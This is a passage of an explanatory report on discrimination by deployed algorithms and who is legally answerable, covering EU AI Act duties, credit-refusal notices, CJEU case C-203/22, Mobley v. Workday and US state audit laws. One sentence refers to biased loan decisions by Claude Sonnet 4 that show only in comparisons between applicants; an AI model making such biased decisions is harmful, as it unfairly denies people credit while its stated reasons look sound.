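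Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital system may get it, but a small one has less bargaining power and probably fewer staff who can interpret it. Even before the change, many hospitals relied on what the supplier told them. In a 2023 national survey, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias.

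Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, and how people should oversee it. They must also cover how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for, but only "when appropriate", which leaves the provider some room to omit those results. A buyer would therefore do well to ask for them in writing.

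### Reasons for refusing credit

People affected by a decision rarely see a model card, and most could not use one. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, which are much shorter. The lender must normally notify them within 30 days and either give the reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that an applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision, however complicated the model.

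The notice helps an applicant spot an error, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else, and may show them what to improve. But the official commentary on the law advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each reason counted against the applicant. Such a list can easily omit a learned bias.

Suppose a woman from group B applies for a loan. The lender compares her points for each input with the average applicant's, one of the methods the commentary accepts, and reports the four largest shortfalls.

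| Input | Points compared with the average | In the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | −9 | Yes |
| Length of credit history | −7 | Yes |
| Recent late payment | −6 | Yes |
| Income | −5 | Yes |
| District | −3 | No |
| Type of employer | −2 | No |
| Type of phone | −2 | No |
| Time of day she applied | −1 | No |

Her total is 35 points below average and the cut-off is 29 below, so she misses it by 6. Suppose that the last four inputs affect the score only because they reveal people's group, and that the lender's past decisions were biased against group B. Together these proxies lower her score by 8 points, so without them she would have got the loan. None of them appears in the notice, although every reason in it is true.

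Listing all eight inputs would help only a little, because the bias may also lie in how heavily the model penalizes an input rather than in which inputs it uses. If the model learned from loan officers who treated short credit histories more harshly in group B, "length of credit history" would be an accurate reason but would still hide the bias. As with Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the bias would show only in a comparison with other applicants.

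### The right to an explanation in Europe

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what a good explanation contains, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), she found the refusal hard to understand because her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and another court then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

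The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's ruling that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because the person could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

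Dun & Bradstreet also could not refuse just by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This could matter a good deal for bias, because a regulator might recognise a proxy that the applicant would miss.

The suggestion about changes in the data is more informative than a list of reasons, but it has a similar weakness. The woman in the example would have got the loan if the four proxies had matched the average applicant's. She would also have got it if she had not paid late, because the extra 6 points would have brought her exactly to the cut-off. A lender could truthfully give only the second explanation and leave her thinking that the late payment was the whole problem.

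The right in C-203/22 applies to automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these can include a credit score, but perhaps not one that a loan officer properly weighs against other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the affected person can ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

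Article 86 applies to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It doesn't generally cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so many hospital patients will get no new right from it. Neither article 86 nor the court's ruling expressly requires an organisation to tell people how the system performs for their group. Someone who suspects discrimination therefore still needs group comparisons, which only an organisation, regulator or researcher with many people's results can make.

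### Writing a useful bias statement

The person using the advice needs something different again. Suppose a hospital tests its sepsis alert and finds that it misses more cases among patients who need an interpreter. It could put this statement in the staff guidance:

> This alert misses more sepsis in patients who need an interpreter. Last year it caught 63 of 90 cases in these patients (70%) and 504 of 600 in everyone else (84%). The true gap is probably between 4 and 24 percentage points. We think this is because staff record fewer symptoms when they don't share a language with the patient, but we haven't confirmed it. We are keeping the alert because 60 of the 90 patients had antibiotics within three hours, compared with 40 of 85 the year before we introduced it. Patients who need an interpreter should have the manual sepsis check every four hours, with the interpreter, even if there has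 been no alert. If the alert goes off, staff should respond as usual, because it is right about as often for these patients as for others.

The range comes from the standard formula for the difference between two proportions:

0.14 ± 1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/600 + 0.70 × 0.30/90) = 0.14 ± 0.10

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the group with only 90 cases. Leaving out the range would make the 14 points look more certain than they are. Calling the result preliminary and waiting for more data would leave the nurses uninformed for another year.

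The reason for keeping the alert is the weakest part, because antibiotics may have come sooner due to new staff or better training rather than the alert. The hospital's AI committee should therefore ask for a better comparison. The committee also needs details that would only distract a nurse, such as the version tested, the other groups examined and the smallest gap the test could have detected.

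Here is the kind of disclaimer that a hospital might use instead:

> This tool may perform differently in some populations and is not a substitute for clinical judgement.

This is true of practically every medical model, so a nurse learns nothing from it. It could even do harm, because a nurse who suspects that the alert is unreliable for minority patients might start ignoring alerts about them, when the actual problem is missing alerts. The hospital's lawyers may still prefer it, because a written record of a known gap could become evidence in a lawsuit.

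Where a warning appears matters as much as its wording. It would do more good in the sepsis checklist, or at the top of the record of any patient who needs an interpreter, than in the alert window, which never opens for the patients the alert misses.

Even a clear statement may not be enough. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't stop biased software from changing people's choices, but it didn't include a specific instruction, so the hospital's version might work better. The hospital can find out by counting how many of the extra checks nurses do and measuring whether patients with interpreters now get antibiotics as quickly as everyone else.

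Patients and their families could get a much shorter version in their own language. It would say that a computer program helps staff spot serious infections, that the program misses more of them in patients who need an interpreter, and that anyone who feels worse or seems confused should call a nurse and ask for the interpreter. The hospital can post the percentages on its website. Nurses should do the extra checks even if no one calls, since a patient with sepsis may be too ill to call.

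## Who is answerable when a deployed system discriminates?

A warning about a known bias does not help people the system has already harmed. Someone who has unfairly lost a job or a loan needs to know who is legally responsible, but several organisations usually contributed to the decision.

| | What they control | Whom they can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which past cases are in the records | The developer, for using the records for the wrong purpose |
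| Developer | The label, the inputs and the testing | The data supplier, or the deployer for its settings |
| Deployer | Whether to use the system, and the cut-off | The developer, for not explaining how the system works |
| Person who decides | The final decision | The software, or the manager who told them to use it |

Each of these excuses can be partly true. The developer of the health-cost algorithm could say that it predicted cost well, and the hospital could say that its doctors were free to enrol other patients.

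Blame is even harder to assign when each party adds only part of the disparity. Suppose 1,000 younger people and 1,000 equally qualified older people apply to an employer that uses a vendor's software to shortlist applicants.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shortlists | 500 of 1,000 | 430 of 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Recruiters interview | 250 of 500 | 185 of 430 | 0.86 |
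| Whole process | 250 of 1,000 | 185 of 1,000 | 0.74 |

The vendor and the employer can each show a ratio above 0.8 for their own stage, even though the whole process fails the four-fifths rule. The older applicants could still sue over the software alone, because the rule is only a rough guide and a gap as large as the software's would arise by chance about two times in a thousand. But they would need the shortlisting figures, which only the vendor and the employer have.

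### Mobley v. Workday

A leading American case on this question is against a vendor, Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company on 21 February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether they do.

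Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 on and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says closely matched the contract work he was already doing there.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they sound. If one in 20 applications like his normally passed screening, and the results were independent, 100 in a row would fail only 0.6% of the time. If one in 50 passed, this would happen 13% of the time. The court did not have to weigh this evidence, because on a motion to dismiss it assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the claim is plausible.

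### When is a vendor the employer's agent?

American laws against job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software company, it was neither. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. According to Proskauer, the amended complaint added the argument that Workday was its customers' agent.

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that argument as plausible in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and several appeals courts elsewhere had held that an outside company becomes an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and Mobley alleged that employers had delegated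 them to Workday's software.

Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the software's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program only carries out the employer's instruction. Workday's tools allegedly take part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Under this theory, a vendor's liability depends on how much its software contributes to the decision.

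Workday pointed to an earlier ruling in which the regional appeals court refused to hold individual supervisors liable as agents. Lin replied that supervisors have limited resources and work under their employer's close control, and that neither was true of Workday as Mobley described it.

At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be. Lin thought the agent theory was meant to close that gap.

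The theory lets applicants sue the vendor, but it doesn't excuse the employer. Lin noted that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who similarly warns employers to vet vendors that advertise their products as free of bias. But Mobley sued only Workday, which makes sense because the complaint involves more than 100 employers and one supplier.

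Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it didn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving only the disparate impact claims. Even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not prove it intended them.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally as a collective action, which people have to opt in to. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". A person meets that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received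 the result or the software rejected the person automatically.

This was a procedural decision with a low standard of proof. Its only effect was that possible members would receive notice of the case, and Workday could challenge the group again once both sides had gathered evidence. Workday objected that employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

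Workday then argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

By then new named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In a ruling of 22 June 2026, Lin let the California claims proceed even for people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor is liable for its own conduct under this state law, so the plaintiffs don't first have to prove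 that an employer broke the law.

Lin also allowed a claim that the software can infer disability from proxies such as medical leave. She had dismissed an earlier version in March, and Bussing had doubted that screening software could tell that someone had cancer or asthma. The plaintiffs now allege that the software needn't identify the illness, because gaps and patterns in someone's work history could be enough to lower their score. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she didn't decide whether it was true.

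Workday denies all the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology considers only qualifications. Considering only qualifications would not be a complete defence, even if the software never receives anyone's race or age, because a qualification can act as a proxy for either. The point about control is more relevant, but in the experiments on biased recommendations, people with full control still tended to choose the candidates the software recommended.

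### Workday's attempt to break up the case

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to decertify the collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

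Workday's best argument is that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. Employers can switch the features off, and only 112 of the roughly 600 employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched one on. The three features also come from two companies, which trained them on different data, so a bias in one might not exist in the others.

Workday adds that applicants report the same result, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This is much less persuasive, because most applications fail at any employer. Suppose 2% of older applicants get an interview at employers without the features and 1% at comparable employers with them. Applicants would report almost constant rejection from both, although the features had halved their chances. Only the interview rates for older and younger applicants could show that effect.

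The plaintiffs don't seem to have those rates for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused any disparity. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. That would probably work for many applicants, but it would misclassify people who graduated late and miss those who leave the year off their CV.

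If Workday wins, members of the collective would have to bring their own cases. Few could afford to, because each would need much the same statistical evidence about the software.

### Who has the evidence?

In May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, which the plaintiffs had requested. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs replied that Workday advertises its testing in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Workday can therefore tell the public that it rigorously tests its products while withholding the results from the plaintiffs.

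The privilege is defensible, because a company that had to hand every bad result to its opponents might choose not to test at all. But the ruling gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their tests, as Maatman and colleagues advise, and a secret test can't help a hospital, employer or applicant decide whether to trust the product.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants. Workday's contracts let it release that data under a court order, but she found that this didn't give it the legal control that the rules require. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, and she encouraged everyone involved to reach an agreement. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it hires with the same tools.

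### A claim about disclosure

*Kistler v. Eightfold* avoids much of this difficulty because the plaintiffs don't have to prove a disparity. Eightfold sells software that assesses job applicants before a person looks at their applications. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company on 20 January 2026, alleging that it compiles hidden reports on applicants from sources such as social media. They say this breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act because applicants get no chance to correct mistakes (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026).

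The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court. In April Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the Act covers agencies that sell reports on consumers, whereas Eightfold makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants provide. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see and correct what such a company holds about them. That would help someone whose job history is recorded wrongly, but it wouldn't show whether the model marks down older people.

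### Federal law after the 2025 order

Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact cases. Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give them low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the job discrimination laws, had supported Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited.

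Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so private lawsuits such as Mobley's can continue. But the order matters most where evidence is hardest to get, because an agency can demand records before it sues and a rejected applicant can't.

Credit law has changed more. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act used to recognise disparate impact, but a new version that took effect on 21 July 2026 doesn't. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, so the hypothetical lender that scored people by district would be liable if it did so to keep out group B. If it just never checked for a disparity, it now faces much less risk of action by the federal regulator.

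The new regulation may not settle the question. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so borrowers can argue that the Act itself still covers unintentional discrimination. This argument is harder to make than it is in employment because the Act doesn't expressly mention effects. Mortgage applicants are better placed because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

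### Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and requires employers to tell people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion.

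Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that, under Connecticut's SB 5, an employer's use of automated decision technology has not been a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026. The state's human rights commission may consider tests for bias but doesn't have to. Mills calls this the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state. The rule may change less than that suggests, because American courts already held that employers can't avoid liability by delegating a decision. Its main practical value is probably that employers no longer have any reason to try that defence.

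Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189 in May 2026. Mills writes that the replacement keeps the duty of reasonable care, while other summaries describe a narrower law about notices, explanations and human review. Mills's account is weak evidence that the duty survived, because he also writes that the 2024 Act took effect in February 2026, although the legislature had already moved the date to June. The enacted text is a safer guide for companies than these summaries.

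A developer that fails to test its model could breach a duty of reasonable care, but if the law only requires notices, it could still sell a biased product as long as it disclosed everything required.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, including combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 to publish that figure and keep using the tool.

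The city's rules also exempt many tools. A tool that merely assists a recruiter is covered only if its output counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the recruiter's conclusion. An employer that decides its recruiters give the score less weight than the interview therefore doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that is breaking the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025, and called the enforcement ineffective. City staff had sent complaints to the wrong place and had reviewed employers' published audits only superficially. The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

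The department agreed to most of the recommendations. According to Mills, fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A month of unlawful use could therefore cost up to $44,000 per tool, which is a small sum for a large employer. Publicity might worry such an employer more, but only if somebody checks whether it is complying.

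### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act assigns each party its own duties in advance, to keep them from blaming each other. It classifies software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, along with some AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act places most of the duties on the developer, which it calls the provider. Under Article 10, the developer must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A developer that buys skewed records can't simply blame the seller. Under Article 14, the developer must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override it.

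Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Under Article 27, public bodies and lenders must assess the risks to people's rights before they start using such a system.

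A deployer can also become a provider. If an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, the system becomes high-risk and Article 25 gives the employer the provider's duties. This seems fair, because the chatbot's developer may not know how the employer is using it. But the employer can't examine the pretraining data, so it will have to depend heavily on paired tests and comparisons of its own applicants.

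None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption gives developers a reason to launch early and delay major changes, including some that might reduce bias.

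### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU law expects companies to look for bias, but data protection law heavily restricts their use of information such as ethnicity. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The same amendments added Article 4a, which extends that exception to deployers and to some other systems, if using the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

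The company has to show that it could not detect and correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also limit who can see the sensitive data, not share them with other companies, record why it needed them, and delete them after correcting the bias. Age and sex are not in the specially protected categories, so a company doesn't need the exception to compare results by age or sex.

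It should often be possible to show strict necessity. In the earlier two-district example, estimating people's groups from their addresses hid most of the loan officers' discrimination. A lender with that problem would have good grounds for asking a sample of applicants about their ethnicity. But Article 4a doesn't oblige applicants to answer, and those who distrust the lender may be the least likely to do so.

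### Who compensates the person?

A breach of the high-risk duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fine doesn't go to the person who lost the job. To get compensation, that person normally has to sue the employer under equality law, which already applies.

The shortage of evidence is a problem in Europe too, but the EU's Court of Justice has partly addressed it. In *Meister* (2012), an employer had rejected an applicant twice without saying whether it had hired someone else. The court held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court could count the employer's refusal to disclose it as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

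The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026. A patient who is physically injured because a defective model missed their illness may be able to claim from the developer without proving negligence. The rules don't cover discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant can't use them.

### Should liability depend on results?

The strongest argument for liability based on outcomes is that intent is a poor test for software. A model has no intentions, and its developers may not know what it learned. Even a company that found out and kept selling the model might escape liability under an intent rule, because American courts distinguish knowing about a harm from intending it. Liability for outcomes also puts pressure on the organisations that can measure a disparity and retrain the model, which applicants cannot do.

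Opponents, including the Trump administration in Executive Order 14281, answer that such liability pushes employers to balance their numbers by race to avoid lawsuits. The worry has some basis, since selecting equal shares of each group is easier than proving that a test is necessary. But an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity, and one that equalised its figures by applying different standards to different races could be liable for disparate treatment. The pressure is probably greatest on small employers that can't afford the statistical analysis needed for a defence.

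Chance can also create a disparity. Suppose an unbiased employer gets 100 applicants from each of two groups and interviews 10% of applicants on average. It will fail the four-fifths rule more than half the time. Treating every failure as discrimination would punish employers more or less at random, so courts need to ask how likely chance was to produce the gap. Chance is unlikely to explain a failure by a vendor with millions of applications.

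Vendors object that they would be held liable for their customers' choices. Workday doesn't decide which jobs to advertise, how to configure a feature or what a recruiter does with a score. A court could address this by considering only the disparity the feature adds. If older applicants did equally well before and after an employer switched it on, the vendor should not be liable for that employer's prejudice. If their chances fell at hundreds of employers after each switched it on, it would be hard to believe that individual recruiters were to blame.

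Liability might also discourage employers from using software that is less biased than their staff. The same laws apply to human decisions, but a recruiter's prejudice leaves fewer records, so an employer might feel safer with the recruiter. Making employers keep better records of human decisions is a more sensible response than exempting software from liability, because under an exemption nobody would have to show that the software was the fairer choice.

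Some companies want protection from liability if they have tested for bias. A better rule would count testing in a company's favour only if the company discloses the method and results, including the bad ones, and can show what it changed. Complete protection would reward companies for running easy tests, and New York's experience suggests that officials may not notice when a test is too easy. Giving no credit for testing would leave companies with little reason to test except under a lawyer's supervision, where the results can stay secret.
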